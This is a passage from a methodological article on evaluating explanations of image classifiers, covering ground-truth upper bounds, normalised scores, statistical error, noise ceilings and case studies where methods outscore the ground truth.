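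1. Find the direction in which a small change to z would increase s(z, t) fastest, and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
2. Find the gradient of the class score, ∇g(z), which shows how the class score changes with each number in z.
3. Multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results: D(t) = ∇g(z) · v.

Suppose z has only two numbers and the gradient of the "vase" score is (0.3, 0.1). If the direction for "flowers" is (0.8, 0.6), then D = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, and a step of length 0.1 in that direction raises the "vase" score by about 0.03. If the direction for "wooden table" is (−0.6, 0.8), then D = −0.18 + 0.08 = −0.10, so moving towards "wooden table" lowers the "vase" score.

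For each image, one language model writes 100 candidates from the class name, and a second model that can see the image writes 30 more. FaithTrace calculates D for all 130 and returns the highest. The results for ResNet-18 are averages over 1,000 images:

| Texts chosen by | Average D | Share of texts with negative D |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.088 | 83% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.024 | 44% |
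| TEXTER | 0.062 | 31% |
| FaithTrace | 0.161 | 4% |

No method that chooses from the same list can beat FaithTrace on this measure, so its first place isn't evidence that its explanations are more faithful. A second measure in the paper, which takes larger steps and records the classifier's confidence, isn't independent either, because the steps go in the same direction v.

The table is more informative about the other two methods. If 0.161 is the best possible score with this list and −0.088 is the score for random choice, TEXTER gets 60% of the way from random to best and Text-To-Concept gets 45%. Using zero as the baseline would underrate both methods, because random choice scores well below zero. Its negative average is odd, since the texts were written to suit the class. A likely reason is that v also points away from the image's current position in CLIP's space, and moving away from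 a good example of a class tends to lower the class score.

The highest score found by a search is therefore a good second upper bound beside the ground truth. Researchers would add the ground-truth text to the candidates, score the whole list and report both the ground truth's score and the highest score. If the two are close, no candidate scores much better than the ground truth. If the highest-scoring text is well ahead, researchers should read it. It may describe the classifier better than the supposed ground truth, or it may exploit the test, as the text about red roses did.

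When scores vary by chance, as they do with generated images, the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, so the winner needs to be scored again on new images.

A bound found by search applies only to the list of candidates searched. FaithTrace returns the highest of the 130 values, so a negative result means that every candidate would have lowered the class score. This happened for about 4% of the images, where the list evidently lacked a good explanation. This score also has a true maximum. Since v has length 1, D cannot exceed the length of the gradient, which is about 0.32 in the two-number example. Calculating this maximum takes almost no compute, but there may be no text that reaches it.

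Oikarinen and colleagues used a search like this to test their crowdsourcing method. For each hidden unit, they tried every ImageNet class name and broader category, and kept the one whose labels correlated best with the unit's responses. They treated that correlation as the known value and checked their cheaper estimates against it. Hidden units have no class name, but the same search could give an upper bound for methods that use the same vocabulary.

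### Judges that ignore the explanation

Some procedures score an explanation by giving it to a language model and measuring how well the model predicts the classifier's outputs on new examples. This works only if the predictions depend on the explanation.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested the assumption on text classifiers, such as one that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, using four language models as judges. In the simplest condition, the judge received a description of the task and the class names, but no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour. It predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs correctly on several datasets.

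A score of 70% is higher than it sounds, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test examples. A judge that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. To reach 70%, it also has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The judge and the classifier probably make mistakes on the same ambiguous texts.

Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the judges and worsened those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712. Gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the judge could rely less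 on prior knowledge.

One remedy is to hide the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the judge has to learn from the explanation what each label means. Poché and colleagues found that a baseline that "explains" each prediction by naming the predicted class then beat every real method. From this baseline, the judge could learn what the hidden labels stood for, but nothing about how the classifier works. Researchers use the same text as the upper bound for output units. In a test with hidden labels, a class name's high score may only measure how well it reveals what the label stands for.

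The judges had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so a stronger model might make better use of explanations. The researchers also didn't determine whether the judges failed to use helpful explanations or the explanations contained little useful information.

A ground-truth explanation can help to separate those two possibilities. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how other language models would answer yes-or-no questions. The questions had no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 couldn't succeed just by knowing the subject. They first confirmed that GPT-4 predicted better with ground-truth explanations. They then tested real explanation methods and found that, averaged over all topics, none beat giving no explanation. Since GPT-4 could use a good explanation, the methods were the more likely problem.

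For image classifiers, the choice of test images matters in the same way. Suppose a judge has to predict which of 100 photographs of vases will get a high score from the vase detector, and only the 90 that contain flowers will. With no explanation, the judge can guess "high" every time and score 0.90, so even a perfect explanation can add only 0.10. If half the vases are empty, the same guess scores 0.50, and the ground truth can add up to 0.50, which makes it easier to tell whether the judge is using it.

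## Calculating and reading the gap

The normalised score combines the scores of the method, the lower baseline and the upper bound into a single number. It is easy to calculate, but it depends on the measure and becomes almost meaningless when the baseline and upper bound are close together.

### The normalised score

Let M be a method's average score, R the lower baseline and G the score of the ground truth, all from the same procedure and the same units. The normalised score is

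N = (M − R) ÷ (G − R)

N is 0 for a method that matches the baseline and 1 for a method that matches the ground truth. It is negative if the method does worse than the baseline and above 1 if the method outscores the ground truth.

The example below uses the reference scores that Kopf and colleagues measured for class names on ResNet18's output units. The method is invented.

| Measure | Random names (R) | Method (M) | True names (G) | N |
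|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.43 ÷ 0.51 = 0.84 |
| MAD | −0.11 | 3.85 | 6.46 | 3.96 ÷ 6.57 = 0.60 |

N measures only how far a score has moved from one reference point to the other, not what share of the text is right.

The choice of baseline also affects N. In a second version of the test, Kopf and colleagues' random names averaged 0.52 and 0.08, and the true names' MAD was 6.59. With these values for R and G and the same method scores, N would be 0.83 and 0.58. The change is small because R and G are far apart.

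Researchers should average the scores across units before calculating N. Suppose one unit has R = 0.50, M = 0.70 and G = 0.90, so N is 0.5. A second has R = 0.50, M = 0.60 and G = 0.52, so N is 5. The average of the two N values is 2.75, which is far from both. Averaging the scores first gives an N of 0.15 ÷ 0.21, or 0.71.

### Why AUC and MAD disagree

AUC saturates once the images generated from a text get stronger responses than nearly all the control images. After that, it can barely rise however strong the responses become, while MAD keeps rising with them.

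The next table shows the effect, assuming that both sets of responses follow bell curves with the same spread and that the true text has a MAD of 6.

| Text | MAD | AUC | N from MAD | N from AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 1 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Fair | 2 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Good | 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| True | 6 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

By AUC, the good text has almost reached the upper bound. By MAD, it is only halfway there.

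Saturation can hide differences between real methods. On hidden units in ResNet18, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT tied at an AUC of 0.93, but CLIP-Dissect's MAD was 3.85 (the figure used for the invented method) and INVERT's was 3.23. On ResNet50, INVERT led by 0.01 on AUC, but CLIP-Dissect led by 0.36 on MAD. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge may favour it.

Saturation can also hide noise. In Kopf and colleagues' check with ten random seeds, the AUC averaged 1.0000 for "hard disc", with a standard deviation of 0.0001, and 0.9919 for "beer bottle", with a standard deviation of 0.0038. The generator may have been more consistent with hard discs, but AUC cannot exceed 1, so an average that close to 1 leaves almost no room for variation.

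Neuroscientists face the same problem when they measure how reliably a program can distinguish two patterns of brain activity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) introduced a measure that still reflects the separation between the patterns after accuracy reaches 100%. MAD can do the same when reported alongside AUC, but it is too sensitive to extreme responses to be a good replacement.

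### What each gap shows

| Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perfect score − ground truth | Limits of the procedure, or a ground truth that is incomplete |
| Ground truth − method | Room for improvement |
| Method − random text | Information that the method's text conveys |
| Description − class name | Value of the added detail |
| One method − another | Which method does better under this procedure |

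The first gap has several possible causes, and researchers can't tell them apart from its size alone. They can test the image generator by replacing its images with photographs that people have checked. If the ground truth's score rises, the generator was probably the cause. If it doesn't, the description may be incomplete, or the behaviour may be weak, as with the detectors that Li and colleagues built with α = 0.5.

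Suppose random text scores 0.50, the class name 0.70, the method 0.80 and the ground truth 0.85. N is then 0.86 with random text as the baseline, but 0.67 with the class name. The second value is more informative if readers already know the class and want to know what else the classifier relies on.

For a comparison between methods A and B, the baseline cancels out:

N(A) − N(B) = (A − B) ÷ (G − R)

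As long as G is above R, neither affects which method comes first. Researchers can therefore rank methods on the same units without an upper bound, but they need one to judge how much a lead matters. A lead of 0.02 is 4% of the range if G − R is 0.51, but 20% if G − R is 0.10.

### How much a score varies by chance

If each of n images gives a correct prediction with probability p, the standard error of the score is

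√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For one detector from Li and colleagues' benchmark, tested on 20 images with a true rate of 0.90, the standard error is 0.067. Averaging over all 130 detectors reduces it to 0.006 if the errors are independent.

The 130 detectors' scores are probably not independent, because the detectors cover only about 40 kinds of object. Buses, for example, appear in five colours, so an image generator that draws buses badly would lower five scores at once. If detectors for the same object shared all their errors, the benchmark would contain about 40 independent results, and the standard error would be at least 0.011.

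This problem also affects tests of language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a correction called clustered standard errors, which accounts for correlation between scores in the same group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

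The formula also works badly for a single detector. A 95% interval is commonly calculated by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. For 18 correct predictions out of 20, the interval is 0.77 to 1.03, which includes impossible scores. For 20 out of 20, it has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals are usually too narrow in small tests. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. The Wilson interval is 0.70 to 0.97 for 18 out of 20, and 0.84 to 1 for 20 out of 20.

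Using more images per detector reduces only part of the error in the average score. Suppose the true scores of different detectors average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the 130 detectors are a sample from a larger population. With 20 images per detector, the standard error of the average is 0.0104. Doubling the images per detector lowers it to 0.0096, while doubling the number of detectors lowers it to 0.0073.

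### Comparing texts unit by unit

Some units are easy to describe and others are hard, so two methods' scores tend to rise and fall together. A paired comparison uses this. It takes the difference between the two scores on each unit, then calculates the average and standard error of those differences. Miller gives an equivalent formula:

paired standard error = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

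where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

CLIP-Dissect's lead of 0.36 on ResNet50 shows how much pairing can matter. The MADs of the two methods have standard deviations of 2.57 and 2.26 over 50 units. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 0.48, which is larger than the lead. If both methods labelled the same 50 units and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the paired standard error would be 0.16, and the lead would be more than twice that. The published averages and standard deviations don't include the correlation, so readers can't tell which standard error is closer to the truth.

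Separate error bars for each method therefore aren't enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise argues that one error bar per model on a leaderboard can't in general support every comparison between models. Researchers can solve this by publishing the score of every text on every unit. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of language-model scores, and the same calculations apply to explanations.

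Pairing is just as useful for the gap between a method and the ground truth. To show that a method has reached the upper bound, researchers should decide in advance how small a gap they would treat as negligible, say 0.03, and check that the whole interval for the gap lies between −0.03 and 0.03. A gap that isn't statistically significant is not enough, since the test may be too small to detect a real difference.

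Evaluators should also score the ground truth twice with different random seeds. Both runs use the same text, so any gap between their scores is due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a check of this kind, comparing two samples from the same language model.

### An interval for the normalised score

M, R and G all contain error, so N does too. If the three errors are independent and small compared with G − R, the standard error of N is approximately

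√(SE(M)² + N² × SE(G)² + (1 − N)² × SE(R)²) ÷ (G − R)

When N is near 1, error in the baseline has little effect on it, but error in the ground truth affects it almost as much as error in the method. In the AUC example, the standard errors of G and R, from Kopf and colleagues' 50 units, are 0.013 and 0.030. If the method's standard error is 0.020, the standard error of N is about 0.045, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93.

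The errors usually aren't independent, because all three scores come from the same units. A bootstrap allows for this:

1. Draw units at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. Keep each unit's three scores together.
2. Average the scores in the new set and calculate N.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

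If several units belong to the same group, such as the five bus detectors, researchers should draw whole groups. With few units, the interval will be too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found for simple averages.

If every unit responds to the same photographs, chance enters through the choice of both units and photographs. Drawing new sets of both at once seems natural, but Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, showed that this counts the measurement noise three times. When both sets are large, their correction is approximately

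corrected variance = 2 × (variance from redrawing units + variance from redrawing photographs) − variance from redrawing both

They derived it for people and stimuli in brain experiments, but it applies to any test in which two such factors jointly determine the result.

### When the range is too small

Suppose random text scores 0.50, the ground truth scores 0.55, and the method scores 0.53, give or take 0.03. N is then 0.6, but the method's true score could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.56, so N could be anywhere from 0 (no better than random text) to 1.2 (better than the ground truth).

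Errors in G make this worse. If the ground truth's true score were 0.53, N would be 1 without any change in the method. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, warns that the estimate of a ratio is unreliable when its denominator is noisy and close to zero. It recommends methods designed for ratios, such as Fieller's theorem. When the denominator might be zero, Fieller's interval can extend to infinity, which correctly reflects how uncertain the ratio is.

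Using more images reduces the standard error of N, but the number needed rises quickly as G − R shrinks. For N to have a standard error of 0.1 when G − R is 0.05, the method's own standard error must be at most 0.005, which takes about 10,000 images in a test that scores each prediction as right or wrong. At the speed Kopf and colleagues report, generating them would take over 13 hours on three graphics cards. When G − R is 0.40, about 160 images are enough. If G − R is very small, it is better to report the raw scores without N and look for a test that separates the ground truth from random text more clearly.

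### Units on which a method fails

An average can also hide complete failures. If the ground truth scores 0.90 on ten units, a method that scores 0.82 on all ten has the same average as one that scores 0.90 on eight and 0.50 on the other two. The second method is more dangerous if nobody knows which two units it fails on, because its explanations of those units are no better than guessing.

In Kopf and colleagues' results, for example, INVERT's AUC on the vision transformer DINO ViT-S/8 averaged 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, that much variation means at least one label scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

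Researchers should report how many units the method fails on, for example those where its description scores no higher than a random one. Scores for single units are noisy, so each unit needs enough images. Researchers should also report this count for the ground truth, because if it fails on the same units, the method may not be the cause.

### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

Neuroscientists use a more established upper bound called the noise ceiling. In a typical experiment, several people look at the same images in a brain scanner. For each person, researchers record how differently a brain region responds to each pair of images. A computational model predicts these differences, and its score is the average correlation between its predictions and each person's results. Even a correct model would score below 1, because scans are noisy and people differ.

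Nobody knows the correct model, so Nili and colleagues estimate its score from the variation between people. They calculate two figures:

- For the upper estimate, they average everyone's results and correlate the average with each person's. This is too high, because each person's own noise is included in the average.
- For the lower estimate, they correlate each person's results with the average of everyone else's. This is too low, because an average over a limited number of people is still noisy.

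If the estimates were 0.48 and 0.40, a model that scored 0.30 would have reached between 63% and 75% of the ceiling. Reporting this range is more honest than dividing by a single figure. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* divides by one figure, but its method includes each person in the average, which raises the ceiling and makes the percentages conservative.

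Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best one reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1. The same advice applies to explanations. When the ground truth scores only 0.65, improving the test may be more useful than improving the explanation methods.

For the usual correlation measures, the upper estimate is a true maximum, which a ground-truth text is not guaranteed to be. Schütt and colleagues obtain the estimate by finding the set of differences that best fits everyone's results, so no model can score higher on the same data. But a ground-truth text shows what an actual description can achieve, whereas the upper estimate may be higher than any sensible model can reach.

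Choosing the wrong measure can still make a correct model score below incorrect ones. Nili and colleagues used a known model to simulate 12 people's brain responses. With one type of correlation, the true model scored highest and its score fell between the two estimates, but with another, two simpler models scored significantly higher.

The ceiling also depends on assumptions about noise. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* compared several estimates on real scans. The ceiling was higher when the calculation treated the noise at successive moments as unrelated than when it allowed it to persist.

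Researchers can't copy this method directly for an image classifier, which normally gives the same response to the same image every time. The nearest equivalent is the comparison of human descriptions, where one person's text stands in for the output of an explanation method. For explanation methods that write a different text on each run, *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* is a useful precedent because its ceiling allows for variation between runs of the model as well as between people. An explanation agent's average over several runs is likewise more informative than its best run.

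### What to report

A reader who wants to check a claim about the gap needs the following:

- the exact wording of the ground truth and the lower baseline, and who or what wrote them
- the raw scores M, R and G beside N, and the top of the scale if there is one
- the number of units, groups of related units, images per text and random seeds
- an interval for N, and paired intervals for the gaps
- the number of units on which each text does no better than random text
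- a second measure, if the first is close to saturation

This invented example covers 100 detectors in unrelated categories, with 40 test images for each text. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a perfect score is 1. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Text | Average score | N | Detectors where it does no better than random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.49 (0.47 to 0.51) | 0 | – |
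| Class name | 0.55 (0.53 to 0.57) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) | 38 |
| Method A | 0.78 (0.75 to 0.81) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.81) | 14 |
| Method B | 0.74 (0.72 to 0.76) | 0.64 (0.60 to 0.69) | 3 |
| Ground truth | 0.88 (0.86 to 0.90) | 1 | 1 |

Method A's average is 0.04 higher than method B's (paired interval 0.01 to 0.07), so the lead is probably real. Method A's average is 0.10 below the ground truth (paired interval 0.08 to 0.12). Method A also fails on 14 detectors, while method B fails on only 3, so someone who needs a usable description of every detector might reasonably choose method B.

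## When the upper bound fails

Researchers should doubt an upper bound when a method scores above the ground truth or when the ground truth barely beats the lower baseline. A method can outscore the ground truth without anyone having made a mistake, because the ground-truth score is only a lower bound on the highest attainable score (S(g) ≤ S*). A ground truth that barely beats the baseline is often a more serious problem, because a test that gives correct and useless texts similar scores is of little use for evaluating methods.

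Either result can occur by chance, so researchers should first calculate an interval for the gap. If the gap is real, they can look for its cause.

### Why a method might beat the ground truth

| Possible cause | Does the method deserve its lead? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The ground truth is terse or incomplete | Yes | Add the missing detail and score it again |
| The ground truth is wrong or garbled | Yes | Ask people who don't know its source to check it |
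| The method chose its text by the score | No | Use fresh images and a different measure |
| Only the method's text contains the class name | No | Remove the name from every text, or add it to every text |
| The method's wording suits the judge | No | Use a different judge and human readers |
| The judge can't make sense of the ground truth | No | Reword the ground truth more simply |

Several of these can be true at once.

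### Captions that help a machine but not people

The clearest example of wording that suits a judge comes from image captions. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) used sets of ten nearly identical video frames. The reader of a caption has to pick the frame it describes, so random guesses are right 10% of the time. The human captioners could see all ten frames and concentrated on small differences, such as a backpack barely visible in one of them. ClipCap, an automatic captioner, was given only the target frame and produced short, vague and often inaccurate captions.

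CLIP picked the right frame in 27.9% of the 1,872 sets when it read ClipCap's captions, but in only 17.4% when it read the human captions, which ought to be the upper bound. Thirty-six online workers then saw both kinds of caption for 1,044 of the sets.

| Reader | Human captions | ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

CLIP scored 50.0% because the researchers took all 522 sets on which it had succeeded with ClipCap's captions and added 522 on which it had failed. The fair figure is 27.9%, but the reversal holds without the inflated one. On the full collection, CLIP did better with ClipCap's captions than with the human ones, while people did well with the human captions and little better than guessing with ClipCap's.

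CLIP turns a caption into a vector and picks the image whose vector has the largest dot product with it, without checking whether the caption is true. An inaccurate caption can therefore work better than an accurate one. Suppose the target frame has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a similar frame has (0.6, 0.8). An accurate caption, "the vase whose tulip hasn't opened yet", might have the vector (0.7, 0.7). Its dot product with both frames is 0.98, so it doesn't help CLIP choose between them. An inaccurate caption, "a table with some phones on it", might have the vector (0.9, 0.4), which gives 0.96 for the target and 0.86 for the other frame.

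ClipCap may be good at producing such captions because it starts from CLIP's own vector for the image and turns it into words. CLIP could then recover part of that vector from the words, even if they mean little to a person. Dessì and colleagues point out that both systems use CLIP, but they don't know how CLIP manages the task. They did rule out that the captions only help to exclude frames from much earlier or later in the scene. With just two neighbouring frames as alternatives, CLIP still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Many explanation methods also use CLIP, so a CLIP-based judge could give them the same advantage.

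Unlike ClipCap in that study, the language model in *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) was trained with a reward for descriptions that CLIP, or one of six similar models, placed close to photographs of the class. In 33 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, these descriptions classified images better than a standard set of 80 templates. For CLIP on flower species, accuracy rose from 63% to 74%, yet 45% of the descriptions contained no useful information about the flower. A typical phrase was "Click to enlarge photo of", followed by the flower's name. Such phrases probably work because they often accompany photographs on the web. A careful human description without them could score lower despite containing more information.

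The models also differed in which descriptions they scored highly. On bird species, 84% of the descriptions written for CLIP were informative, but only 23% of those written for SigLIP were. A text that scores highest because of one model's biases should therefore lose much of its lead when another model scores it, provided the second model isn't a different version of the first.

Human readers are a stronger but imperfect check. If a unit responds to a texture that people barely notice, a correct description may help them very little.

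### When the ground truth really is worse

Training a captioner to score well with a judge model can still produce sensible captions. In a follow-up, *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained ClipCap to write captions that would help CLIP pick the right image out of 100. On a collection of web images, CLIP's accuracy was 94.4% with the new captions, 82.5% with the original ClipCap's captions and 81.6% with human captions.

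People also did better with the new captions, which makes that result less suspicious. When they chose among ten similar images, they were right 47.6% of the time with the new captions, 42.8% with the human captions and 36.2% with the original ClipCap's. The human captions probably did worse than the new ones because they were texts attached to images on websites, and many made little sense elsewhere. One reads "digital art selected for the #". The new caption for the same picture, "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars", is much more useful to someone who has to find it.

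The result for people is less certain than it looks. The experiment used 500 sets of images for each type of caption. If each set received one answer, the 4.8-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors.

Poor writing can also lower the ground truth's score. In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training for Ground-truth-level Natural Language Explanations*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) trained a model, OFA-X, to answer questions about pictures and explain its answers. For each of three datasets, they selected 300 questions that the model had answered correctly. At least five online workers answered each question themselves, rated how well the human and generated explanations justified the answer, and said which explanation they preferred. A rating of 100 would mean every worker found the justification fully adequate.

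| Dataset | Rating, human | Rating, OFA-X | Preferred human | No preference | Preferred OFA-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X (questions about photographs) | 89.9 | 89.5 | 31.1% | 25.0% | 43.9% |
| e-SNLI-VE (does a sentence fit the picture?) | 85.0 | 85.7 | 34.0% | 24.4% | 41.1% |
| VCR (questions about film scenes) | 87.6 | 68.9 | 53.4% | 20.2% | 26.4% |

OFA-X's lead in preferences on VQA-X is unlikely to be due to chance, even on the cautious assumption that workers who saw the same question always agreed, which would leave only 300 independent votes. On that assumption, its 7-point lead on e-SNLI-VE could be due to chance. OFA-X and the human explanations are even closer in ratings than in preferences. Plüster and colleagues write at one point that OFA-X's ratings beat the human ones on both datasets, but their figures put it slightly behind on VQA-X. OFA-X roughly matched the human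 explanations on these two datasets and fell well short on the third.

Some of the human explanations in e-SNLI-VE contain errors. One was meant to support the answer that a baby is wearing a hat, but ends "it does not baby is wearing a hat". It received a rating of 40, while OFA-X's explanation received 93. Another contains the claim that a woman can't be both Asian and blonde. OFA-X learned from explanations like these, but with about 400,000 examples it could learn the usual pattern without repeating every error. Correcting the human explanations and repeating the comparison would show how much these errors affect the results.

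Even a clear win would not show that OFA-X's explanations are faithful, because such ratings measure plausibility, as Plüster and colleagues acknowledge.

### Selection and leaked class names

FaithTrace and the CLIP-Score results showed that choosing a text by its score can inflate that score, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is probably another case. Its method, SIEVE, generates images from each candidate description and discards the candidate if the images don't reliably activate the unit. The paper then compares methods by how reliably images generated from their descriptions activate the unit. On hidden units in ResNet-50, SIEVE reaches 86% and CLIP-Dissect 58%.

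On output units, where the researchers measured similarity to the class name, the two methods score almost the same, at 0.455 and 0.446. The comparisons use different layers, so selection may not explain the whole difference. But a human description of a hidden unit could easily score below 86% just because nobody had screened it the same way.

Testing labels on fresh images from the same generator corrects only for luck, so a different measure is also needed. LINE uses generated images to choose its labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested how well those labels predict units' responses to real photographs, using SigLIP to judge how well each label fits each photograph. LINE stayed ahead on four of six networks. On the other two, which recognise scenes, LINE had led on CoSy, but the older method Describe-and-Dissect did better on photographs, with correlations of 0.064 against 0.051 and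 0.057 against 0.036. All these correlations are low, and the first difference could be chance, but the second suggests that LINE's lead on that network depended on the test.

A leaked class name is easier to detect. Suppose a judge scores how well a text matches the class "vase". The ground truth, "it has flowers in it", gets 0.74, and a method's text, "a vase, probably a flower vase", gets 0.81. Researchers can replace "vase" with "object" in both texts and score them again. If the method's text falls to 0.60 and the ground truth stays at 0.74, the name caused the lead. They should also look for near-synonyms such as "urn".

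In tests that use an image generator, leaving the class name out of a prompt can produce the wrong image. For example, a prompt that mentions only flowers may produce a meadow. Including the class name in every prompt, as Li and colleagues do, is better.

### A misleading lead in bird descriptions

A misleading comparison of scores can also make a method appear to beat the ground truth. In *Describe Me an Auklet*, Noble and Ilinykh (2023) trained one network to describe bird species and another, the listener, to recognise species from descriptions. The listener first learned 180 species from photographs and human descriptions. It then received one description, either human-written or generated, of each of 20 new species and classified photographs from all 200. The researchers averaged the results over five different sets of new species.

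| Photographs | Texts about the new species | Correct first guess | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species | Human | 19.1% | 44.1% |
| New species | Generated | 8.6% | 25.1% |
| Familiar species | Human | 36.4% | 75.1% |
| Familiar species | Generated | 43.7% | 74.1% |

A random first guess would be right 0.5% of the time. The human descriptions work as an upper bound on the new species, but on the familiar ones the listener does better after reading generated texts. Noble and Ilinykh suggest two possible reasons. The generated texts may be poor, with the listener relying on common features and spurious correlations. Or the human descriptions may be less informative than expected, because the people who wrote them left out what other people already know.

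The test's design suggests a simpler explanation. The texts described only the 20 new species, since the listener already knew the other 180. A good description of a new sparrow adds a plausible wrong answer for photographs of familiar sparrows, so the listener misidentifies more of them. A poor description matches fewer photographs and causes fewer of these mistakes. The generated texts have no advantage when the listener gets five guesses, which fits this explanation because one extra candidate matters less there. Researchers could check this by letting the listener choose only among the 180 familiar species. If the generated texts lost their lead, they would not have been more informative.

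A judge can be biased towards the ground truth as well as towards a method. The listener was trained on human descriptions, so the human texts' measured lead on new species may be too large. A different way of generating texts made the generated texts more distinctive, but the listener's accuracy fell from 8.6% to 6.8%. The researchers suspect that it couldn't use the unfamiliar phrasing.

### When the ground truth barely beats the baseline

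In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested whether heatmaps help people understand image classifiers. They included an "oracle", an artificial heatmap designed to point to the right answer, as an approximate upper bound on how much any heatmap could help.

They recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. They assigned participants at random to seven groups, which left about six people in each. One group saw no explanations. The others saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the oracle, either with the 32 practice examples only or with the test questions as well. Everyone did two tasks:

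- **Choosing a model.** Two networks had the job of detecting trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one of them on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Participants said which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 images. Three further questions asked which one a company should use at a station.
- **Predicting the effect of blur.** Participants saw an image, the network's answer and a copy of the image with a large blurred area. In 12 questions, they said whether the blur would change the answer.

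| Heatmap | Shown with | Choosing a model | Effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle | Practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the one without explanations. When people saw the oracle throughout, the gains were 7.8 and 11.2 percentage points. The published margins imply 95% intervals of about −5 to 21 and −5 to 27 points, respectively, so the oracle could have been useless or very helpful. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because those margins treat all answers as independent even though each person gave 12 or 15.

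This limits what the experiment can show about any heatmap. Grad-CAM did about as well as no explanation at choosing a model, but that doesn't show it is useless, because an excellent heatmap could produce the same result if even the oracle has no clear effect. The normalised score doesn't help, because the range is so small that SmoothGrad's 48.9% would become −2.4.

Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect very small improvements, but it was also too small to detect moderate ones. If the true gain were 7.8 points, they would need more than 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it at their corrected threshold.

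### Was the oracle hard to read?

Adding participants would not solve the problem if people didn't understand the oracle. In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle or a rectangular area when a network detected a train or bus, and some other object when the network detected neither. If both networks gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter highlight. According to Im and colleagues, the difference between the two heatmaps always indicated which network to choose.

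Someone who knew this code could therefore have answered all 12 questions about individual images correctly, scoring at least 80% on the 15 questions. Participants who saw the oracle throughout averaged 75.6%, so they can't all have worked out the code. Participants' comments also suggest confusion. One person who had seen the oracle during practice thought that a network "looks for long horizontal smears".

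The oracle did help some people notice the most important difference between the networks. Five of the 12 who saw it mentioned false alarms on cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six who saw no heatmap. In the blur task, it may have distracted people. The network's "no train or bus" answers didn't change when the image was blurred, and five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, but only four of the 12 with the oracle did. The oracle was also less informative in this task, because it didn't indicate the right answer to every question.

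Poor presentation therefore seems to explain at least part of the failure. Researchers could test this by explaining the code to another group in a sentence or two. If that group answered nearly all the image questions correctly, the task would be sound and the original presentation would be the problem. If it scored barely higher than the first group, the problem would more likely be the task or the participants' attention.

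The original result would still matter, since people usually have to interpret real heatmaps without a code. But 75.6% would then be an estimate of how well people read an unfamiliar heatmap, rather than how much information a heatmap can convey.

### Finding the cause of a small range

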